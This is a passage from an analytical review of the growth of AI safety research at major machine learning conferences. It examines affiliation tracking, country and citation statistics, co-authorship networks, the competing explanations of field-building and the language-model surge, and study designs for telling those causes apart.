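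Missing information may also hide some kinds of work more than others. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints, measured the ratio of actual co-authorship between academics and company researchers to the level expected if authors mixed at random. Reassigning papers with unknown affiliations raised this ratio by about 0.08 to 0.15, to between 0.33 and 0.47. Many of those papers were collaborations between universities and companies, in which a safety organization's contribution is easiest to miss.

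In an online comment, Kidd mentions organizations that keep up-to-date lists of the papers they contributed to. Comparing those lists with the Tracker's 2,328 safety papers would measure how often the Tracker misses a paper's link to each organization, including when the paper doesn't credit the organization.

### The choice of organizations

The list's creators knew which organizations had become prominent by 2026 when they made it, which could bias the trend in either direction. The list may omit a group that supported safety research in 2019 and has since closed, which would make the early share too low. It may also omit a group founded in 2025 because few people have heard of it yet, which would make the recent share too low and exaggerate the decline.

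*Whose Safety?* itself had support from a newer programme. Silva did most of her work on the paper during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety and Ethics, according to a note on its first page. The Tracker would link a similar ICML paper to that programme only if the programme were on the list.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew the boundary of the field differently. It used a list of 35 labs, chosen from references in earlier work, to help collect safety papers. The list includes small specialist groups such as Redwood Research and Palisade Research, but also Meta and Google Research, where most people work on other things. Adding large general labs to a list will raise the number of linked papers, but the increase is not evidence of more field-building. It would be sensible to test for this by repeating the Tracker's calculation with several lists, including one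 limited to organizations that already existed in 2019.

The lenient rule for non-corporate organizations should matter much less for the trend than for the rankings. It affects which organization gets credit for leading a paper, but a paper with a Mila author is linked to Mila regardless of who led it.

### What a link leaves out

Even a complete list would be an imperfect measure of the safety community's influence, because much of that influence goes uncredited. A student might choose the subject after a safety workshop, then write every paper at a university, with public funding. Someone who finished a MATS fellowship in 2022 has no reason to thank the programme for a paper begun in 2025. Researchers may also use a safety organization's methods, tests or research questions and cite its work without mentioning it in the acknowledgments.

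This kind of influence should grow as former fellows take university jobs and train their own students. One would therefore expect the share of linked papers to fall if field-building had succeeded, but also if language models had drawn in thousands of researchers who had never heard of MATS.

The links can also exaggerate the role of field-building. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic build language models and have commercial reasons to study how to control them, so some of their papers would count as linked even if no philanthropist had ever funded safety research. At least 107 of the roughly 600 linked papers have an author from one of these companies, and as many as 232 do if no paper has authors from more than one of them.

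The 15 percent figure therefore measures visible participation by tracked organizations. It can't show whether a credited grant caused a paper, or how many uncredited papers depended on earlier work by the same groups. But unless the 2026 data are badly incomplete, safety organizations did not write or directly pay for most of the additional papers.

### Countries and institutions

The best figures on where safety researchers work come from ETO's Research Almanac. They cover the whole English-language literature from 2019 to 2024 under a very broad definition of safety. An article counts toward every country where one of its authors works. The last column covers the most-cited 10% of articles in each year.

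| Country | Safety articles | Share of all safety articles | Share of most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% |

All these shares are somewhat underestimated because some articles lack information about where the authors work. In its previous edition, ETO found that, among articles with English titles or abstracts, Chinese authors tend to be less common in safety research than in AI research as a whole.

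China has been catching up with the United States quickly, which the six-year totals don't show. ETO reports that output grew by 365 percent in China and 66 percent in the United States. If that growth was steady, Chinese organizations published about 460 safety articles in 2019 and 2,100 in 2024, while American organizations published about 1,500 and 2,500. China's output would then have risen from less than a third of the American figure to about 85 percent of it.

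Most of the institutions with the most safety articles are universities and public research institutes. Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588, the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 452 and Stanford with 445. The top ten companies include Microsoft with 326 articles, IBM with 241, and the German engineering company Robert Bosch. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, although the tenth company has only 76 articles.

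That ranking differs from the Tracker's partly because ETO's definition includes much work on the reliability of ordinary systems, which matters to a maker of car parts. Literature databases can also miss papers that companies publish on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex, a large open database of research, and had to collect them from the company's site.

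Strauss and colleagues found 795 papers on safety and reliability from six universities and 383 from five companies, published between January 2020 and March 2025. These make up about 13 percent of the universities' generative AI papers and 18 percent of the companies'. The figures don't describe universities or companies in general, because they chose leading institutions and all six universities are American.

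*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives a narrower count for China from just before the conference share jumped. It reports an average of nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI systems over the previous six months, or almost 180 a year at that rate, and names 11 research groups that wrote a substantial portion of them. The count isn't limited to papers accepted at the three conferences.

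No comparable breakdown by country or type of employer appears to exist for the safety papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2025 or 2026. Silva and Oduro labelled only titles and abstracts, and the Tracker's creators looked for names on their list but did not classify every author's employer. It is therefore unknown how many of the 804 unlinked papers from 2026 came from Chinese universities, companies outside the list or American academics who had changed subject.

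## Citation and co-authorship patterns

Conference acceptance depends on a few reviewers, while citations come from anyone who later finds a paper useful. Safety articles receive more citations than the average AI article, but no published study appears to compare safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR with similar papers from the same year. The largest co-authorship study measures how separate safety researchers are from ethics researchers, but not from other machine learning researchers.

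### Citation averages

ETO found an average of 28 citations per safety article in its data for 2018 to 2023, compared with 16 for all AI articles. ETO's earlier edition, which covers 2017 to 2022, gives averages of 33 and 16. Both safety averages use ETO's very broad definition of safety.

The later edition dropped 2017 and added 2023, when safety output jumped, and new articles have had little time to collect citations. The fall from 33 to 28 therefore does not mean that interest faded.

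ETO also reports countries' shares of the most-cited tenth of safety articles. The table compares these with their shares of all safety articles, using data from the two blog posts and the latest tables in ETO's Research Almanac.

| Period | US: all articles | US: top tenth | China: all | China: top tenth | Europe: all | Europe: top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 58% | 12% | 20% | 19% | 15% |
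| 2018–2023 | 30% | 44% | 12% | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 30% | 12% | 16% | – | – |

The American share of the top tenth nearly halved, as did the American share of all safety articles. In each edition, American organizations had between 1.4 and 1.5 times as many top articles as expected from their total output. The decline is therefore weak evidence of any change in the standing of American work, and changes in ETO's database probably account for some of the decline.

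Averages can mislead because a few articles receive most of the citations. In the latest Almanac, American safety articles average 48.1 citations, but the 1,643 in the top tenth average 235.3 and the rest about 18. The top-tenth articles make up 14 percent of the American total but account for about 68 percent of its citations. The concentration is even more extreme at Carnegie Mellon University, where 126 of 646 articles account for 79 percent of citations.

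ETO reports an average of 28 citations for safety articles and 16 for AI articles, but it doesn't report medians, so it is unclear whether a typical safety article is cited more than a typical AI article. For example, the averages would be the same if nine safety papers had 10 citations each and a tenth had 190, while ten other AI papers had 16 each. The median would then be 10 for the safety papers and 16 for the others.

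### A fair comparison

Age and growth also affect the averages, in opposite directions. Safety output grew faster than AI research as a whole, so safety articles are newer on average, which lowers the safety average. If both grew steadily from 2017 to 2022, about 30 percent of safety articles came from the final year, compared with 24 percent of all AI articles.

Fast growth raises a field's average citations per article, because many new papers are citing a small stock of older ones. If safety and AI papers had equally long reference lists and cited only work published in their own field two years earlier, ETO's growth rates alone would give safety articles about 29 percent more citations on average than AI articles.

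The mix of subjects may matter more than either. ETO's total for AI includes a lot of applied work, such as medical studies, while its safety articles include much research on core machine learning methods, which other researchers can use in many settings. In the invented example below, every safety paper has exactly the average number of citations for its year and type.

| Type of paper | Average citations | Per 100 AI papers | Per 100 safety papers |
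|---|---|---|---|
| Core machine learning, 2019 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Core machine learning, 2023 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Applied AI, 2019 | 15 | 40 | 0 |
| Applied AI, 2023 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| **Overall average citations** | | **17.5** | **30.5** |

The safety average is 74 percent higher only because more of the safety papers are about core methods. This gap is about the same as the one between ETO's averages of 28 and 16. The gap in ETO's data may have other causes, but raw averages aren't enough to rule this one out.

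The standard remedy is to divide each paper's citations by the average for similar papers:

normalized score = citations to the paper ÷ average citations to papers of the same year and field

Every group of safety papers in the example would have an average normalized score of 1. One very highly cited paper can still dominate such an average, so another useful measure is the share of safety papers that rank in the most-cited tenth of all papers from their year and field. If safety papers are cited like other papers, that share should be 10 percent. ETO's top tenth can't be used to calculate this share because it contains only safety articles.

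Safety papers at the three conferences are most naturally compared with other main-track papers that the same conference accepted in the same year. The Tracker has 370 safety papers for 2024, so about 37 of them should be in the most-cited tenth if safety papers are cited as often as the rest. Comparing them separately with papers on language models would help show whether any citation advantage comes from safety or from the popularity of language models.

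Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used a stricter form of matching to study how social media influencers affect citations. They collected more than 8,000 machine learning papers from tweets posted between December 2018 and October 2023, along with control papers matched on nine characteristics. The papers that influencers shared had significantly more citations than the controls. Researchers could match safety papers with controls in the same way, although matching can't remove unrecorded differences, such as writing quality.

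The result would still depend on which papers count as safety research. A commenter on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* pointed out that its citation ranking for 2019 omitted the paper on corrupted images, which would have come first by a wide margin. The database did include AugMix, a related paper with about a quarter as many citations. According to the commenter, the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors from DeepMind.

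### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship in a dataset of 6,442 safety and ethics papers. They preferred co-authorship to citations because co-authors have worked together, whereas a citation is a noisy sign of influence. Their network links any two authors who have written a paper together. The full network of 20,690 authors was too sparse to analyse, so they kept the 4,564 with at least two papers.

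In one study, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. The share is lower for each group alone, at 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, because a collaboration between the groups counts against both but only once in the total. For example, 735 collaborations within safety, 568 within ethics and 265 between them would produce all three percentages. If authors with those numbers of collaborations chose their partners at random, about 51 percent of collaborations would be within a group.

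Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject, which can't be quite right. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, and 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51 percent, had keywords from both fields. A joint paper contributes the same keywords to each of its authors, so someone with only safety keywords cannot have written a paper with someone who has only ethics keywords. For the network to have any links between the groups, Roytburg and Miller must have placed at least some of the mixed authors in one group or the other.

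The same method may make co-authors look more alike than they are. Two people who wrote all their papers together always get the same label, whatever their other interests, so some of the 83.1 percent is automatic. A better test would label two co-authors using only the papers they did not write together, then check whether their labels match.

### Separating the divide from chance

Roytburg and Miller compared their results with two null models, which are random versions of the network that show what to expect without a real divide:

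- **Shuffled labels.** All the links stay in place, but the safety and ethics labels are dealt out again at random. If the results hardly change, they have little to do with who works on which subject.
- **Rewired links.** Each author keeps the same number of co-authors, but the co-authors are different people. The usual method takes two links, A–B and C–D, replaces them with A–D and C–B, and repeats this many times. If the results hardly change, they follow from some authors having many more co-authors than others.

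They generated 1,000 random versions of the network for each model. The p-value is the fraction with a more extreme result than the real network.

One test counted the pairs of authors linked by a short chain of co-authorships. Co-authors are one step apart, and a co-author's co-author is two steps away.

| Maximum steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
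| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

A chain of five or fewer steps connects 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when the field labels are shuffled. The divide reduces the number of connected pairs by about a fifth, a clear but modest effect. These cross-field pairs are slightly more likely to be connected than pairs of ethics authors, because the ethics network is sparser. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field is no longer statistically significant.

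Roytburg and Miller also tested how much the connections between the fields depend on a few people. They found the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics authors and calculated how many passed through the authors with the most co-authors.

| Authors with the most links | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

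The top 1 percent, about 46 people, are on 58.0 percent of the shortest chains. Roytburg and Miller take this as evidence that contact between the fields relies on a small elite. But the figure is still 52.9 percent when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, and only about five percentage points are specific to safety and ethics. A senior professor who has written papers with much of a field will be on many of the shortest chains between any two groups in it.

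They also argue that the connections are fragile, because removing the 100 authors with the most links reduces the top 1 percent's share of the chains to zero. The same happens in both null models. The top 5 percent's share falls to 81.8 percent in the real network and 44.2 percent in the rewired one, so the real network is less fragile by this measure.

The co-authorship data have further limits as evidence of recognition. They cover only safety and ethics papers, so they don't show a safety researcher's work with specialists in optimization or robotics. They also leave out authors with only one paper, which removes many newcomers, who are among the most relevant people for judging whether safety has spread. The network combines papers from 2020 to 2025, without those from NeurIPS or ICML in 2025, so it can't show whether the safety community became more open as the subject grew. Its safety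 group is also broad, since Silva and Oduro put nearly three-quarters of the matched papers in other classes.

Co-authorship doesn't measure whether researchers read one another's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* comes closer to measuring this. It used a language model to rate how much 3,536 safety and ethics papers engage with the other field, and the model classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. The scale distinguishes a passing citation from a real discussion, but the study's bibliometric analyses use only titles and abstracts and don't trace which papers cite which.

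### The missing citation network

No study found so far measures how often newer safety papers cite the field's early agendas or the forum posts where many of its ideas first appeared. The Safety Research Tracker lists citation networks as future work, including whether papers linked to tracked organizations cite independent ones and which groups of papers cite one another.

Several projects have used citations to find safety papers without analysing the citations themselves:

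- Kirchner and colleagues, in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), grouped 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 preprints by the similarity of their text. Theoretical work was more common on the forum and applied work among the preprints. They used citations only to collect papers for comparison.
- *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examines 94 alignment papers by hand, starting from four with more than 1,000 citations each. All four concern training models on human preferences or making language models helpful and harmless, so the choice of starting papers favours that branch of the field.
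- The post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers and found about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, judged about 3,000 of these to be safety papers.

The third project left about 5,000 papers out of its safety group even though they cited at least three of the starting works. If most of these papers are about other subjects, they are useful evidence that researchers outside safety recognise and use a good deal of safety work. But Claude kept only papers it was confident about, so some of the 5,000 may be safety papers. The collection also favours work close to the starting papers and underrepresents blog posts, according to the post.

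Forum posts would be hard to include in any citation network. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that publishing outside peer review made ideas harder to share and researchers more likely to reinvent them. Researchers who reinvent an idea have no reason to cite the original post, and those who did read it may cite a later conference paper instead, because reviewers are more likely to accept a paper as a source. A low citation count for forum posts would therefore be weak evidence that forums had little influence.

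Even formal papers can lose citations when they exist in several versions. A former member of the team behind Transformer Circuits, an interpretability research website, commented on the Claude project that the preprint copies of some of the site's papers have almost no citations. Readers presumably cite the web pages, and a search limited to preprints will miss those citations.

### Recognition outside the founding community

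Citation counts would be better evidence of recognition if they separated citations by people at tracked organizations from citations by everyone else. If two safety papers have 100 citations each, but 90 of the first paper's come from people at tracked organizations and only 10 of the second's do, the second has spread much further outside those organizations.

Researchers could make this comparison with the Tracker's data on links to tracked organizations, but they would also need citations from papers outside safety. Citations from unlinked safety papers should increase simply because there are now so many of them. An increase in the fraction of other machine learning papers that cite safety work would be stronger evidence of recognition. Tracing those citations back to the early agendas could also help explain what caused the growth.

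People may cite safety research for reasons unrelated to safety. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field built from events, grants and keyword counts, finds 25 preprints on RLHF and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. It attributes the increase to RLHF becoming a standard way of training commercial language models. An engineer may cite an early RLHF paper only because they want to improve a chatbot, so a citation network would have to separate use of a technique from interest in the problem it was meant to solve.

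## What the existing data say about the causes

The timing of the growth fits the LLM surge, because safety's share of accepted papers jumped in 2024, the first full year in which work prompted by ChatGPT could appear at all three conferences. But research on AI ethics grew much less, and it should have boomed too if the popularity of language models were the whole explanation, since these models can also discriminate against people and leak personal data.

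### Safety compared with ethics

Silva and Oduro used the same two-stage method for ethics papers as for safety papers, so their ten-conference data allow a direct comparison.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth in share | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | × 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | × 13 | 5.9 |

Much of safety's high growth multiple comes from its tiny starting share, but safety also gained about four times as many percentage points. A cause that increased all research on AI harms equally cannot explain that gap. Field-building could, because its organizers and donors set out to promote safety in particular.

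The figures are evidence against the idea that ethics researchers sent their new work to their own conferences. Three of the ten conferences are on ethics, and their share of all ethics papers fell from 40 percent in 2020–2022 to 32 percent in 2023–2025. The ethics conferences accepted only 138 papers in 2020, so at least 180 of that year's 318 ethics papers appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences, where they made up at least 2.6 percent of all papers. By 2025 ethics papers made up 4.2 percent of the total there, so their share had grown at most 1.6-fold.

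A better reply is that ethics had older lines of work that research on language models could replace, while safety under the narrow definition had almost none. Much of the ethics literature concerns problems that predate chatbots, and almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy. If researchers dropped some of those problems to study language models, the new papers would have replaced old ones without raising the total much.

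Silva and Oduro's figures on research about race show this kind of replacement. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025. By an approximate keyword count, those on language models and other generative models rose from 1 to 37. The other race-focused papers doubled, from about 16 to 32, while the ten conferences nearly tripled in size. If the same fraction of all ethics papers in 2025 concerned generative models, there would be about 650 of them, or 3.2 percent of accepted papers, and their share would have risen by roughly half as many percentage points as safety's did. But race-focused papers may not be typical of ethics research, and no one appears to have published a count of generative-model papers for ethics as a whole.

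*Vision Language Models* (Lin, 2025) uses keywords to track topics at ICLR, NeurIPS and the computer vision conference CVPR, and reports that work on privacy and fairness declined from an earlier peak as work on language models expanded. Some researchers may also have moved from ethics to safety. Each move would lower the ethics share and raise the safety share, so the gap between them would exaggerate how much safety gained from outside the two fields.

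Fast growth alone is poor evidence of organized support, because it is also fairly common among machine learning topics without philanthropic backing comparable to safety's. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, CVPR and ACL, the main language-processing conference. Of the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022, 30 had at least tripled by 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 to 2,101, or 16-fold. The Tracker's safety papers rose from 48 to 744 over the same years, also about 16-fold.

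### Which safety topics grew

If the LLM surge drove the growth, the topics that grew most should be those that people working with language models need, whereas if field-building drove it, they should be those that field-builders asked for. The table shows approximate numbers of papers, calculated from Silva and Oduro's percentages.

| Group of topics | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 (55.9%) | 417 (32.5%) |
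| Attacks, defences and constraints | 6 (18%) | 770 (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) |
| Everything else | 3 | 90 |

The group that includes red-teaming, safeguards and training models to behave well accounts for nearly two-thirds of the rise in safety's share of accepted papers. Interpretability's share of safety papers fell, but the number of interpretability papers grew 22-fold, and they rose from 0.3 to 2.1 percent of all accepted papers. The number of agent foundations papers hardly grew, and their share of all accepted papers fell by about half.

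This pattern favours the LLM surge as an explanation. A company that releases a chatbot has to know how users might break its rules and how to train it to refuse, whereas the theory of ideal decision-makers has little commercial use and interests mainly the safety community. But conference papers are a biased sample of that community's work. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work was more common on the Alignment Forum than among preprints, so some theoretical work may have continued outside the conferences.

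In the Tracker, by contrast, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Interpretability therefore gained on robustness in the Tracker, while its share of safety papers fell in Silva and Oduro's data. Much of the disagreement probably arises because Silva and Oduro exclude attacks on image classifiers. The Tracker lists 298 robustness papers at three conferences, while Silva and Oduro list only 127 at ten. Some of this difference arises because the Tracker also covers 2019 and 2026. The two teams may also have classified robustness and red-teaming papers differently, since Silva and Oduro list 422 red-teaming papers and the Tracker lists 286.

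There are so few safety papers from 2020 that labeling a handful of them differently can change which topic ranks first. The totals for all years are more reliable. Interpretability makes up 28 percent of the Tracker's safety papers and 35 percent of Silva and Oduro's, and alignment training makes up 20 and 18 percent, respectively.

How well these totals match what field-builders wanted depends on which of their requests one consults:

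- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* asked for work on side effects, reward hacking and safe exploration. None of these has its own entry in either list of topics. Its call for ways to supervise systems that people can't fully check corresponds to scalable oversight, which has 113 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 papers.
- Open Philanthropy's fellowship topics helped Toner and Acharya choose their search terms for interpretability, robustness and reward learning. Interpretability and alignment training, the closest modern equivalent of reward learning, together make up 53 percent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers.
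- Recent agendas, including one from Anthropic's alignment team, supplied topics such as control and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them). Silva and Oduro found two papers on the first and three on the second. The Tracker has nine and five.

The last result is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's agenda dates from 2025 and few papers written in response could have appeared by the end of that year. Still, most of the growth was in topics that both field-builders and language-model researchers had reason to pursue. Field-builders seem to have had little success at these conferences with topics that only they had reason to pursue.

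### How much growth language models could explain

The safety share depends on how many papers are about language models and how many of those are about safety:

safety share = (LLM share × safety rate among LLM papers) + other safety papers as a share of all papers

The invented figures below show how the LLM surge can raise the safety share even if language-model researchers become no more interested in safety.

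| | Start | End, same safety rate | End, higher safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM share of all papers | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Safety rate among LLM papers | 8% | 8% | 15% |
| Safety papers on LLMs, share of all papers | 0.4% | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| Other safety papers, share of all papers | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| **Safety share** | **0.8%** | **3.6%** | **6.4%** |

Of the 5.6-point rise in the last column, the increase in the LLM share alone accounts for 2.8 points. The increase in the safety rate alone, with the LLM share held at 5 percent, accounts for only 0.35 points. The remaining 2.45 points arise only because both increased.

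Field-building could have had an effect even if the safety rate stayed constant. Thousands of researchers entered language-model research to make the models faster or more accurate, which could have lowered the rate, and field-building may have prevented that. The rate could also rise even if field-building had no effect, since researchers may worry more about safety simply because models have become more capable.

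Estimates of the real share of LLM papers vary widely. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to classify papers from 77 computer science conferences by title and abstract. The only source for ICLR 2026 is a personal blog post, *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (PIRA Blog, 2026), which sorts posters into overlapping topics.

| Source | Conferences | Papers counted | LLM share |
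|---|---|---|---|
| Khanbayov and Kurban | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL, CVPR | Keywords contain "language model" | Under 4% in 2022, 7.8% in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 |
| Xia and colleagues | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | Related to LLMs | About 20% in 2024 |
| Lin | NeurIPS, ICLR, CVPR | Vision-language or LLM terms | 16% in 2023, 40% in 2025 |
| PIRA Blog | ICLR | LLM or foundation-model signal | 41.8% in 2026 |

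Lin's two figures are not strictly comparable. The 2023 data contain 4,372 ICLR papers, but the conference accepted only 1,573 that year, so the data probably include rejected submissions. The 2025 data leave out NeurIPS.

The two series that cover both 2023 and 2025 nevertheless show similar growth, 2.4-fold in Khanbayov and Kurban's data and 2.5-fold in Lin's. The Tracker's safety share grew 4.0-fold over the same period. If it had grown only as fast as Khanbayov and Kurban's language-model papers, it would have reached 3.7 percent in 2025 instead of 6.1 percent. On this rough estimate, the LLM surge alone accounts for a little under half of the rise since 2023. The rest comes from safety papers becoming about 1.6 times as common relative to language-model papers.

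The surge in language model papers appears to explain more of the rise in safety research if the calculation starts in 2022. From then, the language model share grew at least 4.8-fold and the safety share 6.3-fold, so the surge alone would account for at least 70 percent of the rise. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that all safety papers from 2022 were about language models. If many were about other systems, safety papers on language models started from a lower base and grew faster than safety papers overall.

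Direct evidence on the safety rate is poor. PIRA Blog labels 225 of the 2,260 ICLR posters on language models, or 10 percent, as safety, jailbreaks or red-teaming. But it counts interpretability (415 posters) and alignment (503 posters) separately. At the Tracker's average share for 2026, ICLR would have only about 450 safety papers in all, so the blog's labels must be much looser than the narrow definition. They also cover only one year.

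The closest substitute for trend data is *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models. The share of language-model papers at ACL that focus on limitations rose steeply until early 2024, peaked at nearly 38 percent and settled at around 35 percent. Limitations cover far more than safety, but the trend suggests that researchers were becoming more critical of language models in general, which could raise the share of safety papers without any field-building.

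Comparing conferences gives some reason to think that the fraction of LLM papers about safety depends on more than the models. Xia and colleagues put the LLM share of papers above 60 percent at the language-processing conferences in 2024, about three times the share at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. If the same fraction of LLM papers were about safety everywhere, the language-processing conferences would also have had about three times the safety share, or roughly 765 safety papers in 2025. Subtracting the Tracker's count from Silva and Oduro's leaves only 538 for those conferences and four others combined.

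The higher LLM shares in Lin's 2025 data and in *LLLMs*, which gives 75 percent for ACL, weaken the contradiction. They lower the expected number to about 470, which would fit the total only if about 40 of the 3,182 papers AAAI accepted were safety papers. The safety rate was therefore probably higher at the machine learning conferences. The reason may be field-building, which included socials at those conferences, or simply that many language-processing researchers study translation and other tasks with little connection to safety.

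### Other possible causes

Some safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR may be there only because their authors changed where they publish. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established researchers in natural language processing (NLP). They published about 4 percent of their papers at the general machine learning conferences in 2015 and 31 percent in 2025. Among newcomers with at least three first-author NLP papers, the share who published mostly at machine learning conferences rose from 5 percent for those who started in 2019 to 21 percent for those who started in 2024.

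Jurgens attributes the move from NLP to machine learning conferences more to changing publishing habits than to changing research topics. Researchers also have an incentive to move. Jurgens estimates that a paper receives 75 to 118 percent more citations at a machine learning conference than it would have at an NLP one. A researcher who studies jailbreaks and switches from ACL to ICLR raises the safety share at ICLR without doing any additional safety research.

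Moves of this kind can't explain most of the growth. Silva and Oduro's ten conferences include ACL and two other NLP conferences, so a paper that moves from one of those three to NeurIPS doesn't change the ten-conference total. Yet the safety share in their data rose as steeply as the Tracker's. Their count excludes workshops and ACL's secondary "Findings" papers, so a paper that moves from either of those to a main track would still add to it.

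Public attention in 2023 is a more serious alternative explanation. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Silva and Oduro quote interviews from that year in which the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton treated threats to humanity's survival as more serious than present harms such as discrimination. Such publicity could have drawn researchers toward safety and away from ethics even if none of them received a grant. The timing also fits, since researchers probably began most of the 2024 papers in 2023. But no study has measured how the publicity affected their choice of topics.

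Government AI safety institutes were announced too late to have caused much of the 2024 jump. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and an international network began work a year later. Even a project started on the day of the first announcements would have had only about six months before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline. The institutes could have contributed more in 2025 and 2026 by funding outside researchers or publishing tests for others to use.

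Companies can influence research through jobs, access to models and their own safety policies. Silva and Oduro argue that these policies determine which tests developers build, and so what kind of research can attract funding and get published. They have found little direct effect so far, counting only 11 papers mainly about tests for dangerous capabilities, the tests most closely tied to these policies. The effect of hiring is harder to assess, because a doctoral student who writes about red-teaming in the hope of a job at Anthropic would have no affiliation with the company and no reason to thank it. The paper would be among the 85 percent of the increase for which the Tracker found no link.

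Company employment alone probably doesn't explain the growth, because universities were taking the lead in language-model research at the time. Xia and colleagues found that Google ranked first or second by number of papers every year from 2019 to 2023. By 2024, however, Tsinghua University and three other Asian universities were among the leaders.

### Causes that depend on each other

Field-building and the LLM surge partly overlap as causes, because safety researchers helped make language models popular. The 2017 paper that introduced the modern form of RLHF shares two authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. OpenAI later used the method to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. If RLHF made ChatGPT good enough to attract a mass audience, some of the growth that seems to come from the surge began with safety research.

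That argument is limited because developers had other ways to make models follow instructions. Google's FLAN, presented at ICLR in 2022, learned from examples of tasks written as instructions, without human ratings of its answers. A popular chatbot might have appeared anyway, perhaps later or in a less polished form. Companies that wanted a better product did much of the work on RLHF, so philanthropists and safety organizers can't take credit for all of it.

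RLHF may have changed machine learning well beyond safety. Khanbayov and Kurban found that papers on reinforcement learning rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, with faster growth in the last two years. They suggest that research on RLHF and related methods contributed, but they did not test this. Most papers on these methods probably don't count as safety research. PIRA Blog puts 503 ICLR 2026 posters under alignment, RLHF and preference training, while the Tracker lists 457 alignment-training papers from all three conferences over all eight years. An idea from safety research can therefore increase the number of accepted papers without increasing safety's share of them.

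ChatGPT's success in turn gave donors a reason to spend more on safety and brought fellowships more applicants. Public attention and field-building are also hard to separate, because the Future of Life Institute both publishes open letters and funds safety research.

When causes depend on each other, their separate contributions can add up to more than the total growth. Suppose that safety gained 100 papers, of which 40 needed only the LLM surge, 10 needed only field-building and 50 needed both. The field would have lost 90 of these papers without the surge and 60 without field-building, so someone could truthfully credit most of the growth to either cause.

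## Study designs that could separate the causes

To separate the effects of field-building from those of the LLM surge, researchers need to compare people or topics that were equally exposed to the surge but received different amounts of field-building. Economists of science have made such comparisons for grants in medicine, engineering and physics, with mixed results. The table lists five study designs for AI safety. "Unlinked" papers are those with no recorded connection to a tracked organization.

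| Design | Comparison | Data | Key assumption | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding cutoff | Applicants just above and just below the cutoff | Scores, decisions, later papers | The two groups had equal prospects | Too few applicants |
| Difference-in-differences | Change at funded departments and change at others | Papers by department and year | Without funding, both would have changed equally | Funders chose departments already turning to safety |
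| Synthetic comparison | Safety and a weighted mix of other topics | Yearly shares of many topics | The mix shows how safety would have grown unaided | No other topic is similar enough |
| Funding shock | Grantees who lost promised money and grantees already paid | Payment dates, later papers | Payment dates were unrelated to prospects | Other funders replaced the money |
| Tracing | Unlinked papers that draw on early agendas and those that don't | References, full texts | Borrowing reflects influence on the choice of topic | Authors cite agendas for work they would have done anyway |

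### Applicants near a funding cutoff

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In each competition the NIH set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Some applicants with equally good proposals had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget, so Myers could compare winners and losers and separate the effect of the grant from the quality of the applicant. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the competition's topic. Both differences faded after four to five years.

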